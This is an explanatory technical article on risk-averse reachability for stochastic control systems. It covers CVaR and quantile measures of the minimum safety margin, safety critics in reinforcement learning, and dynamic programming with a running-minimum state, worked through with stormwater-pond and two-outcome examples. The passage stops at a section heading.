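# Risk-averse reachability: CVaR and quantile critics of the minimum safety margin

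## What is the minimum safety margin, and what does an average of it hide?

Risk-averse reachability is a set of methods in control theory for judging how safe a system is under random disturbance, as when a drone flies in gusty wind or a pond fills in a rainstorm. Engineers could already check that a system survives every disturbance it might meet, or compute the probability that it fails. Risk-averse methods measure how close the system comes to failure during a run, or how far past failure it goes, and average that distance over the worst few per cent of runs. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) introduced the approach for systems that operate for a fixed length of time. Researchers have since applied it to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to control a system,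 often without a model of how the system works.

### The system, the run and the margin

Time passes in steps. At step k the system has a state xₖ, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The controller chooses an input uₖ, chance supplies a disturbance wₖ, and the three together fix the next state:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

A policy is the rule the controller uses to choose its actions. Some policies use only the present state, while others use the whole history since the start. A run is the sequence of states from x₀ to step N. Chapman and colleagues take the starting state as fixed and the disturbances wₖ as independent draws from a known distribution. The disturbances are therefore the only source of chance in a run, and because of them two runs from the same start under the same policy can differ.

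Their 2019 paper illustrates the set-up with a stormwater pond. The state is the water level in feet, and the pond overflows at 5 feet. A natural safety margin is then ℓ(x) = 5 − x: at a level of 3 feet the margin is 2, and at 6 feet it is −1. In general ℓ(x) is the signed distance from the state x to failure, positive on the safe side and negative on the failed side. Sign conventions vary between papers. Chapman and colleagues work with a cost, x − 5 for the pond, and treat a level of exactly 5 feet as an overflow. With the sign turned round, and with a margin of zero counting as safe, their largest cost over a run, G, becomes −M, where

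M = the smallest of ℓ(x₀), ℓ(x₁), …, up to the last state of the run

is the minimum margin. If the water stands at 2, 4, 4.5 and then 3 feet, the margins are 3, 1, 0.5 and 2, and M is 0.5.

Most reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, but a sum is a poor measure of safety because safe periods can offset a failure. A pond that overflows for one hour and stands almost empty for the rest of the week has a large total margin. The minimum margin M is zero or more exactly when the run never fails. If the run fails, M measures how deep the failure was at its worst moment. Because the disturbances are random, M is a random variable whose distribution depends on the starting state and the policy.

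### Reachability against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the standard worst-case method, removes the randomness by treating the disturbance as an opponent. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, set it out as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system out of the failure set and the opponent tries to push it in. The opponent moves second, knowing what the controller has just done. Nobody thinks that wind reacts to a pilot; the device works because, for any given choice of control, some possible disturbance is the worst one, and an opponent who moves second will find it. The value V(x) of the game is the best minimum margin that the controller can secure from x against the worst disturbance. In discrete time, as *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives it, the value satisfies

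V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

The minimum safety margin from state x onward, V(x), is the smaller of the current margin and the best margin obtainable from the next state. Where V(x) ≥ 0, some policy keeps the system safe against every disturbance within the assumed bounds.

Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* that a Gaussian disturbance has no largest value, so its worst case has no sensible meaning. They add that worst-case sets tend to be extremely conservative when the disturbance is merely random. The classical approach is also hard to compute, because it solves the equation on a grid over the state space, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*,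 put the practical limit at six dimensions.

### The discounted equation and the safety critic

Reinforcement learning can avoid the grid. Its algorithms start from some guess for V, apply the right-hand side of the equation to it, and repeat. This reaches the correct answer from any starting guess if the operation is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor each time. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple case to show why the equation above is not a contraction. Suppose that the margin is nowhere lower than −L, and the first guess is the same constant, below −L, at every state. The minimum then always picks the constant, so every repetition returns the same wrong guess.

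Their remedy was to discount the future, so that a low margin counts for less the later it occurs. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, carried the idea over to learning algorithms with a modified equation, here for a system without an opponent:

V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(x′) }

Here x′ is the next state and the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) interprets γ as the probability that the run continues. If the run stops immediately, which has probability 1 − γ, only the present margin counts; otherwise, the lower of the present margin and the best future value counts. For any γ below 1, the operation is a contraction with factor γ, so it has exactly one fixed point.

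The solution of the discounted equation is not quite the minimum margin. Take a system with no disturbance whose margin is 1 for the next k steps and −10 ever after, whatever the controller does. Its minimum margin is −10, but the discounted equation gives 1 − 11γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this value is positive when the failure is at least 239 steps away, so the state is classed as safe even though failure is certain. The error vanishes only as γ approaches 1. Hsu and colleagues developed a discounted equation for reach-avoid tasks, in which the system has to reach a target without failing first. They stress that their equation always errs on the cautious side, unlike the safety-only equation above.

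A critic, in reinforcement learning, is a learned function that estimates how well a run will go from a given point. A safety critic estimates the future minimum margin, from a state or from a state and an action. (Some researchers use the name more loosely; *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) treats safety as a yes-or-no property.) The version with an action, Q(x, u), is convenient because a controller can compare actions without a model of the system. Training needs only recorded transitions. After the system has gone from x to x′ under the action u, the algorithm moves Q(x, u) a small step towards

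(1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

Fisac and colleagues checked the results of such training against analytic and numerical solutions, then used it to learn safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

All of this is straightforward as long as x and u determine x′. Much of the literature assumed that they do. Five of the seven model-free methods in a table by Ganai and colleagues did not account for disturbances. Under random dynamics, the same action from the same state can lead to a good next state on one occasion and a bad one on another. The algorithm raises Q a little after the first and lowers it a little after the second, and over many transitions Q settles near an average. Temporal-difference learning, the general name for such updates, normally works this way. The learner cannot compute an expectation over noise whose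 distribution is unknown, so it uses its current estimate at the one next state it has observed, as Fontanari and colleagues explain for their own method.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) make the averaging explicit in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Their safety critic still guards against an opponent, but it takes an expectation over next states, inside the minimum, to handle the remaining randomness in the dynamics. They prove that this operation is a contraction for any fixed policy, so the training target is well defined. Ganai and colleagues describe the outcome under random dynamics as the expected maximum cost of a run, which in terms of margins is the mean of M. That is only approximately right, because averaging at every step inside a minimum differs from averaging the minimum itself, and this error matters for critics of the whole distribution.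 With either kind of averaging, an ordinary safety critic for a noisy system does not estimate the bad tail of M.

### Two measures of the tail

The quantile of M at risk level α, called the value-at-risk in finance, is the largest margin that at most a fraction α of runs fall below. At α = 5%, no more than one run in twenty has a minimum margin below the quantile. The quantile does not depend on how far below it those runs fall.

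The conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at α is the average of M over the worst fraction α of runs. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give two exact forms of it for costs, and both carry over to margins with a change of sign. CVaR at α is the average of the quantiles at all levels between 0 and α. It is also the solution of a small optimisation problem:

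CVaR of M at α = max over s of { s − E[(s − M)₊] / α }

Here (s − M)₊ is the shortfall of M below s, or zero if M is at least s. To see what the formula does, we can raise the trial threshold s slowly from a very low value. Each small increase in s adds the same amount to the first term. It also adds to the shortfall of every run already below s, which lowers the expression in proportion to the share of such runs divided by α. The expression therefore rises as long as fewer than a fraction α of runs lie below s, and stops rising at the α-quantile. With s at this quantile, the expression equals the average of M over the worst fraction α of runs.

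At α = 1 the result is the mean of M, because s − (s − M)₊ is the smaller of s and M, and its expectation rises to the mean of M once s reaches the largest value M can take. As α shrinks towards 0, dividing by α penalizes any shortfall more and more heavily, so the best s moves down to the lowest margin that can occur, ignoring events of probability zero. CVaR never rises as α falls, so α sets the degree of caution, from the average run to the worst one.

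### An example with two outcomes

Suppose a policy gives M = +1 with probability 0.99 and M = −10 with probability 0.01. Its mean margin is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, even though it fails badly in 1% of runs. A second policy with a margin of 0.89 in every run would have the same mean and never fail.

In 10,000 runs of the first policy, the worst 5% are 500 runs. About 100 of these have a margin of −10 and the other 400 have a margin of +1, so their average, the 5% CVaR, is −600/500 = −1.2. The formula gives the same value. With s = 1, the expected shortfall is 0.01 × 11 = 0.11, and 1 − 0.11/0.05 = −1.2. The 5% quantile is +1, the same margin as in a run where nothing goes wrong.

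| Risk level α | Quantile of M | CVaR of M |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | 0.78 |
| 20% | +1 | 0.45 |
| 5% | +1 | −1.2 |
| 2% | +1 | −4.5 |
| 1% | +1 | −10 |
| 0.5% | −10 | −10 |

The quantile stays at +1 down to a risk level of 1%, then drops abruptly to the worst case of −10. CVaR declines steadily and has already reached −10 at 1%. Using a quantile therefore requires choosing α below the probability of the failure that matters, which is difficult when that probability is unknown.

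In this example, CVaR is the average of M over the worst 5% of runs. Textbooks often describe CVaR as the mean of M given that M is no higher than the quantile, but Chapman and colleagues specify that the distribution must be continuous at the quantile for this to hold. Here the quantile is +1, and 99% of runs have exactly that value. Since every run is at or below +1, the textbook description would give the overall mean of 0.89 instead of −1.2. The correct 5% tail consists of the 1% of runs below +1 and only 4 of the 99 percentage points at +1.

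If the failure is a scrape, with M = −0.1 instead of −10, the failure probability is still 1% and the 5% quantile is still +1. The mean rises from 0.89 to 0.989, and the 5% CVaR rises from −1.2 to +0.78. The CVaR is now positive even though one run in a hundred fails, so a CVaR above zero limits failure without ruling it out.

### Between the worst case and the probability of failure

In 2019, Chapman and colleagues sought this sensitivity to both the chance and the depth of failure. They objected to worst-case reachability because disturbances are seldom adversarial. Most storms do not cause major floods, and a design that assumes the worst storm at every hour may be of little practical use. In the two-outcome example, the worst case is −10 whether that outcome has a probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion.

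For random systems, the alternative available at the time was Abate and colleagues' method, which computes the probability of staying inside the safe set. It replaces the distance to failure with an indicator, a function that is 1 in a failed state and 0 elsewhere. The indicator's maximum over a run is 1 if the run ever fails and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is the failure probability. A slight violation therefore counts the same as a severe one. Chapman and colleagues argue that the distance matters particularly when engineers do not know exactly where the boundary of the safe region lies, and when mild violations are inevitable but extreme ones must not happen. Both conditions can easily apply to a stormwater pond.

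Their criterion includes the older one as a special case. With the indicator in place of the distance and α set to 1, CVaR becomes an expectation, which is the probability of failure that Abate and colleagues computed.

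## What does a good tail value guarantee about failure?

### The risk-sensitive safe set

Choosing a risk level α settles how many bad runs go into the average. An engineer must still decide how good that average has to be. Chapman and colleagues express the requirement through a threshold r, the average depth of failure that the engineer will tolerate in the worst runs. Their risk-sensitive safe set at (α, r) contains every starting state from which some policy achieves

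CVaR of M at α ≥ −r

For the stormwater pond with α = 5% and r = 1 foot, a starting level belongs to the set if some policy keeps the peak level, averaged over the worst 5% of storms, at or below 6 feet, one foot above the rim. A negative r means the policy must leave a reserve, so r = −0.5 requires an average peak of at most 4.5 feet. Chapman, Fauß and Smith point out in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) that building for the worst possible discharge may cost too much, whereas drainage designers can use the average maximum level over a chosen fraction of the worst cases to see how much capacity each degree of caution needs.

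Whether "some policy achieves" the required value can depend on whether a best policy exists. The 2019 paper assumes finitely many controls and disturbances, so only finitely many histories can follow from a given start, and a best policy must exist. With continuous controls, policies may approach the best value without any attaining it. The 2021 journal version, by Chapman and colleagues, therefore admits a state if policies can achieve values arbitrarily close to −r.

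The set shrinks as either parameter falls. A lower r raises the required average, while a lower α can only lower each policy's CVaR, and with it the best value over all policies. Suppose the policy from the two-outcome example, which fails in 1% of runs, is the only one available at some state. With r = 0, the state belongs to the set at α = 20%, where CVaR is 0.45. At α = 5%, CVaR is −1.2 and the state drops out unless r is raised to 1.2.

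When the cost is an indicator of failure (a margin of −1 in failed states and 0 elsewhere) and α = 1, CVaR equals Abate and colleagues' failure probability. Setting r = ε then makes the safe set the same as their maximal probabilistic safe set, which contains the states from which some policy keeps the failure probability at or below a tolerance ε. The 2019 conference paper subtracts one half from both the indicator cost and the threshold because its cost must be negative inside the safe region. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) uses no such shift.

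If the indicator is −1 on failure and 0 otherwise, lowering α only tightens the limit on the failure probability p. CVaR at α is −p/α when p ≤ α, and −1 when p is larger. Requiring CVaR to be at least −r, for any r below 1, is therefore the same as requiring p ≤ αr, so only the product of α and r matters. To add information about failures beyond their probability, a tail average needs a margin that distinguishes shallow failures from deep ones.

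### From the tail average to the failure probability

When the margin M measures distance, its CVaR still bounds the probability of failure, though it is no longer a probability itself. If the CVaR of M at level α is at least 0, then P(M < 0) ≤ α. If more than a fraction α of runs failed, the worst fraction α would all be failures, so their average margin, which is the CVaR, would be negative.

The optimisation formula for CVaR gives a proof that also says something about severity. Let p be the failure probability and D the expected depth of failure, with safe runs counting as depth zero. Let s be the threshold at which the formula reaches its maximum. A CVaR of at least 0 then means

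αs ≥ E[(s − M)₊]

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so s is at least 0. A run that fails by a depth d has a shortfall of s + d, and the failed runs alone therefore contribute ps + D to the expectation. It follows that

(α − p) s ≥ D

If the probability of failure is nonzero, D is positive, so p must be strictly less than α. The gap between α and p must also be large enough to offset the expected depth of failure.

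Chapman and colleagues use the lemma to show that every state in the risk-sensitive safe set at r = 0 has a policy with a failure probability of at most α, so this set lies inside the maximal probabilistic safe set at tolerance α.

For other values of r, adding r to the margin everywhere adds r to M and to its CVaR. A CVaR of at least −r therefore implies P(M < −r) ≤ α. In the pond with r = 1 foot, meeting this requirement means that at most 5% of storms lift the water above 6 feet. It does not limit how often the water rises above the 5-foot rim, because a policy under which every storm peaks at exactly 6 feet meets the requirement even though the pond overflows every time.

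### When the margin is exactly zero

The lemma in the 2019 paper is slightly too strong as printed. According to the lemma, if the CVaR of the maximum cost is at most 0, then the maximum cost is 0 or more with probability at most α, where a maximum cost of exactly 0 counts as failure. A cost that is always 0 is a counterexample. If the pond stands at exactly 5 feet throughout every run, the CVaR of the maximum cost is 0 at every α, so the condition holds, but every run counts as a failure and the failure probability is 1.

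The lemma holds if the inequality in its condition is strict. If the CVaR of M at α is above 0, then P(M ≤ 0) < α, because if none of the runs in the worst fraction α had a positive margin, their average could not be positive. The original condition is also sufficient if a margin of zero counts as safe.

Whether M = 0 counts as a failure makes no difference when M has a continuous distribution, because M is then exactly zero with probability zero. It does matter when the margin is defined to be zero throughout the safe region, which is common in practice. Every safe run then has M = 0, and the printed convention would count all of them as failures.

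### How much the average overstates the failure rate

A failure probability below α does not imply a CVaR of at least 0. Suppose that M is b with probability 1 − p and −c otherwise. For α of at least p, the worst fraction α contains all the failures and a share α − p of safe runs, so

CVaR of M at α = [ (α − p) b − pc ] / α

This is 0 or more exactly when

α ≥ p (1 + c/b)

With p = 1%, b = 1 and c = 10, the smallest level that passes is 11%. An engineer who relies on the CVaR test alone can promise only that fewer than 11% of runs fail, although the true rate is 1%. If the failure is ten times deeper (c = 100), the formula gives 101% and no level passes, because even the mean of M is negative.

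Reliability engineers know this smallest level as the buffered failure probability. Royset (2021), in *Gradients and Subgradients of Buffered Failure Probability*, defines it through the level at which the tail average equals zero. For a general distribution with a positive mean and some chance of failure, the inequality αs ≥ E[(s − M)₊] gives it as

smallest passing α = min over s > 0 of E[(s − M)₊] / s

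The same quantity is used in finance, where low wealth corresponds to a low margin. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) fixes a disaster level and finds the probability of the tail whose mean equals that level. CVaR does the reverse, fixing the tail's probability and finding its mean.

*Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) splits the buffered probability into the probability of failure and the probability of near-failure. In the two-outcome example, these are 1% and 10%. "Near-failure" is a poor name there, since those 10 percentage points are ordinary runs with a margin of +1. The name fits better for a smooth distribution, where the buffered probability also overstates the failure probability by less. If M is normally distributed and just passes at 5%, about 2% of runs fail; if it just passes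 at 1%, about 0.4% do.

Whether this extra caution is a defect depends on what the engineer wants. *Buffered environmental contours* (2019) lists as one advantage of the buffered probability that it contains more information about the tail than the failure probability does. By contrast, the quantile of M at α is 0 or more exactly when P(M < 0) ≤ α, so in the example every level from 1% upwards passes. These levels would still pass if the failures had a margin of −1,000. An engineer who cares only about the failure rate should therefore use the quantile, or the probability itself.

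### The choice of margin changes the verdict

The looseness formula contains the ratio c/b because surplus margin in safe runs offsets failures inside the tail. At α = 11%, ten safe runs with a margin of +1 cancel one failure of −10. Safe runs probably should not be able to cancel a failure, and the number needed to do so depends on how the engineer chose to measure the margin.

Multiplying the whole margin by a positive constant multiplies CVaR by the same constant and preserves its sign, so converting from feet to metres cannot change the verdict at r = 0. But stretching or capping the margin on only one side of zero can change it. The table below applies such changes to the two-outcome example, keeping the system, the policy and the 1% failure rate the same.

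| Margin used | Safe runs | Failed runs | Smallest α that passes with CVaR | Smallest α that passes with a quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | −10 | 11% | 1% |
| Everything doubled | +2 | −20 | 11% | 1% |
| Safe side doubled | +2 | −10 | 6% | 1% |
| Failures capped at −1 | +1 | −1 | 2% | 1% |
| Safe side capped at 0.1 | +0.1 | −10 | none | 1% |
| Safe side clipped at 0 | 0 | −10 | none | 1% |

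The last column never changes, because none of these adjustments turns a safe run into a failed one. They also never change whether a quantile is negative.

Real applications raise the same issue. In a heating example in the 2021 journal paper, Chapman and colleagues want to keep a temperature between 20 and 21 °C. Their margin is the distance to the nearer limit, so it can never exceed 0.5. If 1% of runs stray 1 °C outside the band, no level below 3% can pass, even if every other run stays at exactly 20.5 °C. They chose this margin to express a preference for temperatures near the middle of the band.

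For a stormwater system they clipped the margin at zero on the safe side instead, so that the controller could use the tanks' full capacity without penalty. A clipped M is never positive, so safe outcomes can't offset failures, and for any α its CVaR is 0 only if failures have probability zero. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Samuelson and Yang, 2018) proves the corresponding result for constraints at each step. If the distance is clipped and the threshold is zero, the state must stay in the safe region with probability 1. A clipped margin is therefore useful only with r above 0.

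With such an r, it limits deep failures better than the basic lemma suggests. Suppose that a fraction q of runs fail by more than some depth d, where d is at least r. The other runs in the tail contribute at best zero, so the average depth over the worst fraction α is at least qd/α. If that average is at most r, then

q ≤ αr/d

In the pond with α = 5% and r = 1 foot, at most 1% of storms can raise the water more than 5 feet above the rim. There is still no bound on shallow overflows, as with the unclipped margin.

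### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

All these guarantees assume that the model assigns the right probabilities to the disturbances. A second formula for CVaR shows how much error it can absorb. Chapman and colleagues state it for costs, and for margins it becomes

CVaR of M at α = min over ξ of E[ξM], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

The weight ξ multiplies the probability of each whole run. An adversary may make any run up to 1/α times as likely, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1, and CVaR is the lowest mean margin the adversary can produce. In the two-outcome example with α = 5%, the adversary does best by making failures 20 times as likely. This raises the probability of failure from 1% to 20%, and the mean becomes 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 1 = −1.2, which is the CVaR found earlier.

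A policy with a CVaR of at least 0 therefore keeps a non-negative mean margin under every model within that factor. Bounding the failure rate when the model is wrong requires a smaller α. If no run is more than κ times as likely in reality as under the model, a policy that passes at α/κ under the model also passes at α in reality, because the two reweightings together multiply any run's probability by at most κ/α. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 5% with a model that may be wrong by a factor of 4, the engineer has to test at 1.25%.

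In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) spread the adversary's budget over time. Their adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step, and the product of the multipliers along any run must not exceed η. They prove that the worst-case mean of a discounted total cost under this rule equals the cost's CVaR at level 1/η. The same interpretation applies to M, because any reweighting of whole runs factors into per-step multipliers if each multiplier may depend on the history so far.

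Small errors use up the budget quickly. If the model understates the likelihood of bad outcomes by 5% at each of 100 steps, the ratio can reach 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. Covering that ratio requires an α of about 0.0076, which protects only the mean margin. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 5% with the same error requires an α of about 0.0004. An α of 5% gives a budget of 20, which allows either an error of about 3% at every one of 100 steps or a bad gust that is twice as likely as modelled at four steps, but not five. These are worst-case figures, because a run reaches the full ratio only if an understated outcome occurs at every step.

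The protection covers wrong odds and nothing else. If the model gives a certain storm probability zero, multiplying by 20 leaves it at zero.

### Judging the run or judging each step

The budget applies to the whole run because M is the minimum margin over the whole run. Other methods limit risk separately at each time step, which can be a very different requirement. For example, two systems each run for 100 steps. In the first, 1% of runs have a margin of −10 at every step and the rest have +1 throughout. In the second, each step has an independent 1% chance of a margin of −10, and the margin is +1 otherwise. Seen from the start, the margin at any given step has the same distribution in both systems, with a CVaR at 20% of 0.45, so constraints that look at one step at a time from the start accept both systems or reject both. But the first system fails in 1% of runs and the second in about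 63%, and the CVaR of M at 20% is 0.45 for the first and −10 for the second.

At each step, Samuelson and Yang limit the CVaR of the next state's distance from the safe region, conditional on the history so far. If the CVaR for every step were instead calculated from the start, a plan could meet all its constraints at step 0 and still violate one when re-evaluated later. Conditioning on the history avoids this and suits dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last step. It also reverses the comparison of the two systems above. With a risk level of 20% and a tolerated average distance of 0.5, the second system satisfies the constraint at every step. The first system violates it as soon as a bad run begins, because failure is certain from then on.

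Samuelson and Yang also derive a guarantee for a whole run of T steps. In the notation used here, their constraints keep the state within the tolerated distance of the safe region with probability at least 1 − α at each step. Multiplying these bounds gives a probability of at least (1 − α)ᵀ that the state stays within that distance at every step. With α = 5% and 100 steps, this guarantee is only 0.6%. Raising it to 95% requires α to be about 0.05% at each step. The lemma for M needs no such correction because its α already applies to the whole run.

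Constraints conditioned on the history also bring back some worst-case reasoning. Samuelson and Yang tested theirs on a warehouse that can order at most 32 units a day and whose stock should stay between 0 and 100. The constraint limits the tail average of how far the next day's stock strays outside that range. It must also remain satisfiable on every later day, even after the largest demand in the data, which exceeds the daily order limit. The lowest acceptable stock is therefore higher when more days remain.

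Nested risk, which applies a risk measure to the result of the same measure at the next step, is even more cautious. It gives the adversary the full factor of 1/α at every step, so with α = 5% and 100 steps, the total budget is 20¹⁰⁰ instead of 20. Chow and colleagues call it very conservative because the worst can happen at every step.

Step-by-step conditions are still useful because a controller can often enforce them with little computation. Kishida (2023), in *A Risk-Aware Control*, builds a worst-case form of CVaR into a control barrier function, a function of the state that the controller keeps from falling too fast. When the safe region has flat sides, finding the control input is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. The CVaR of M cannot be handled this way, because the effect of a later dip depends on the lowest margin so far, which the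 present state alone does not record.

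## How can a policy be found that optimises the tail exactly?

For a fixed policy, simulating many runs and averaging the lowest minimum margins gives an estimate of the CVaR of M. The risk-sensitive safe set also requires the best policy. The usual way to find one is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and takes the later choices as fixed. This works for the mean because the mean over all runs is a weighted average of the means from each possible next state, so raising any of those means raises the overall mean. With CVaR at a fixed level, raising the CVaR from one next state doesn't always raise the overall CVaR.

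### A plan that changes halfway

Suppose 90% of runs go from the start to a state A, where M is 5 whatever the controller does. The other 10% go to a state B with two actions. One gives a minimum margin of −2 for certain, and the other gives 0 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. All margins before A or B are at least 5, so they don't affect M.

At a risk level of 10%, the worst tenth of runs, seen from the start, are the ones that reach B. Their average is −2 with the sure loss and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1 with the gamble, so the gamble is better. A planner working backwards applies the 10% level again at B, where the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is −10. It compares −10 with −2 and takes the sure loss. As a result, 10% of all runs fail instead of 1%.

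Control theorists call this time inconsistency. The same criterion ranks the two actions one way at the start and the other way at B, although nothing unexpected has happened. At α = 10%, the adversary who reweights runs can multiply their probabilities by at most ten, and raising the probability of B from 10% to 100% uses that whole factor. Outcomes after B should therefore keep their true probabilities, which means judging them at a level of 100%. The ranking reverses because using 10% again at B gives the adversary a second factor of ten, as nested risk does.

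If the risk level at the start is 5%, the correct level at B is 50%, and the two actions tie at −2. At starting levels below 5%, the sure loss is better. So the right action at B depends on the starting risk level and the probability of reaching B, neither of which is included in the state B.

The best action can also depend on what happened earlier in the run. Suppose a run arrives at B after its margin has already dipped to −5. The sure loss then leaves M at −5, while the gamble leaves it at −5 nine times out of ten and lowers it to −10 otherwise, so the gamble can only do harm. A controller that uses only the present state can't distinguish this run from one that arrives without the earlier dip.

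### Adding the running minimum to the state

In *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, Chapman and colleagues solve the problem by combining the optimisation formula for CVaR with a larger state. The formula already contains a maximum over the trial threshold s. Finding the best policy adds a second maximum, and two maxima can change places:

best CVaR at α = max over s of { s − H(x₀, s) / α }

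where H(x₀, s) is the smallest expected shortfall E[(s − M)₊] that any policy can achieve from the start x₀. Once s is fixed, the inner problem concerns an ordinary expectation, for which dynamic programming works.

The shortfall depends on the lowest margin of the whole run, so the state has to carry that number along. Let m be the running minimum. It starts at ℓmax, the largest margin that any state can have, and at each step becomes min{m, ℓ(x)}. Converted from costs to margins, the recursion for a fixed s begins at the last step with

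J_N(x, m) = (s − min{m, ℓ(x)})₊

and then goes backwards through k = N − 1, …, 0:

Jₖ(x, m) = min over u of E[ Jₖ₊₁( f(x, u, w), min{m, ℓ(x)} ) ]

The recursion counts the shortfall only at the end of the run. At each earlier step, it averages the shortfall over the disturbance and picks the action that minimises this average. At the start, J₀(x₀, ℓmax) equals H(x₀, s). The final step is to solve the recursion for many values of s and take the best one. The search only has to cover the range of possible margins, because a maximum always lies there.

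In the example, the sure loss is better at s = −2 because it never falls below −2, so its expected shortfall is 0, while the gamble's is 0.1 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.08. At s = 0 the gamble is better, with an expected shortfall of 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1, compared with 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the sure loss. The table gives the smallest expected shortfall for three thresholds and the resulting value of s − H/α at three risk levels.

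| Threshold s | Best action at B | H | Value at α = 10% | Value at α = 5% | Value at α = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Sure loss | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0 | Gamble | 0.1 | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| 5 | Gamble | 0.6 | −1 | −7 | −25 |

At 10% the maximum is −1, and the recursion selects the gamble that the backward planner missed. At 2% the maximum is −2, and it selects the sure loss. Tracking the running minimum also gives the right answer for the run that arrives at B after a dip to −5. With s = 0, that run's expected shortfall is 5 under the sure loss and 5.5 under the gamble, so the sure loss is better.

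The search has to cover the whole range of s. For a fixed policy, s − E[(s − M)₊]/α has a single peak, so a simple hill climb finds the maximum. When the policy can change with s, there can be several peaks. In the example at α = 6%, there is a peak of −2 at s = −2 and a higher one of about −1.67 at s = 0, so a search that climbs from the left and stops at the first peak returns the wrong policy.

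Chapman and colleagues prove that a best policy exists if the costs are bounded, the set of controls is compact (for lists of numbers, bounded and including its own limits), and the dynamics and costs are continuous. The theorem also requires the distribution of the disturbance, which may depend on the current state and control, to vary continuously with them. It covers nonlinear dynamics, non-Gaussian noise and safe regions of any shape. It does not cover a failure indicator on a continuous state space, because the indicator jumps at the boundary.

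Proofs for accumulated costs typically require only lower semi-continuity, which permits some jumps. Continuity is needed here because each step takes a maximum that includes the cost and passes the result to the next value function, and this composition does not always preserve lower semi-continuity.

### One set of solutions for every α and r

The recursion does not depend on the risk level α or the threshold r. The engineer uses α only when dividing H by it, and r only when comparing the best CVaR with −r. A single family of functions H(x, s), one for each s, therefore yields the safe sets for every combination of α and r. Changing from a 5% tail to a 1% tail requires only a new search over s at each state, which takes little compute, rather than a new dynamic program. All three risk levels in the table above use the same column of H.

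Chapman and colleagues solve a separate dynamic program for each s, and these programs can run in parallel. A little algebra shows that one is enough. The shortfall (s − M)₊ equals s − min{s, M}, and min{s, M} is the final running minimum of a run whose record starts at s instead of ℓmax. Consider the recursion

W_N(x, m) = min{m, ℓ(x)}

Wₖ(x, m) = max over u of E[ Wₖ₊₁( f(x, u, w), min{m, ℓ(x)} ) ]

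This recursion does not contain s. Its solution W₀(x₀, m) is the highest mean that the final record can have from a starting value of m. Setting m = s gives H(x₀, s) = s − W₀(x₀, s). In the example, the gamble produces −10 in 1% of runs and the record stays at 0 otherwise, so W₀(x₀, 0) is −0.1 and H(x₀, 0) is 0.1, as before. The recursion still needs the enlarged state, but it has to compute W₀ for every m anyway, so a single pass gives H for every s.

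### Carrying out the plan

To run the controller, the engineer looks up the threshold s that maximises s − H(x₀, s)/α for the actual start and the chosen α, and loads the policy for that s. At each step the controller measures the state, applies the action stored for the current step, state and running minimum, and then updates the running minimum, while s stays fixed. Remembering more of the history would not improve the policy, because for a fixed s the problem is to minimise an ordinary expected cost on the enlarged state.

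Chapman and colleagues call this a pre-commitment policy. It is optimal as judged at the start, and the CVaR computed then applies only if the controller keeps to the plan. An operator who stops mid-storm and solves the problem again with the original α may switch to another plan, like the planner who takes the sure loss at B. To replan consistently, for instance after a new forecast, the operator can keep s and the running minimum and recompute the actions that minimise the expected shortfall from there. The old s may no longer be the best threshold under the new forecast, but the plan won't reverse just because time has passed.

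Whether pre-commitment is reasonable depends on whether the same people face many runs or only one. A city that faces hundreds of storms experiences the fraction of bad ones, so a plan that treats them together makes sense. The passengers of a single aircraft that has reached B gain little from the 90% of flights that went to A. In this example the gamble has the better mean at B, −1 against −2, so the passengers could object to the gamble only because of the severity of −10.

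With a fixed s, the objective also doesn't distinguish between margins above s. If a run can't fall below s whatever the controller does, every action has a shortfall of zero, and the policy may let a margin of 5 drop to s even when the drop is avoidable. When several thresholds reach the same maximum, the engineer can reduce this problem by choosing the largest. In the example at α = 10%, every s from 0 to 5 gives a CVaR of −1, but s = 5, unlike s = 0, penalises avoidable dips to margins between 0 and 5.

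### Why a quantile is easier to optimise

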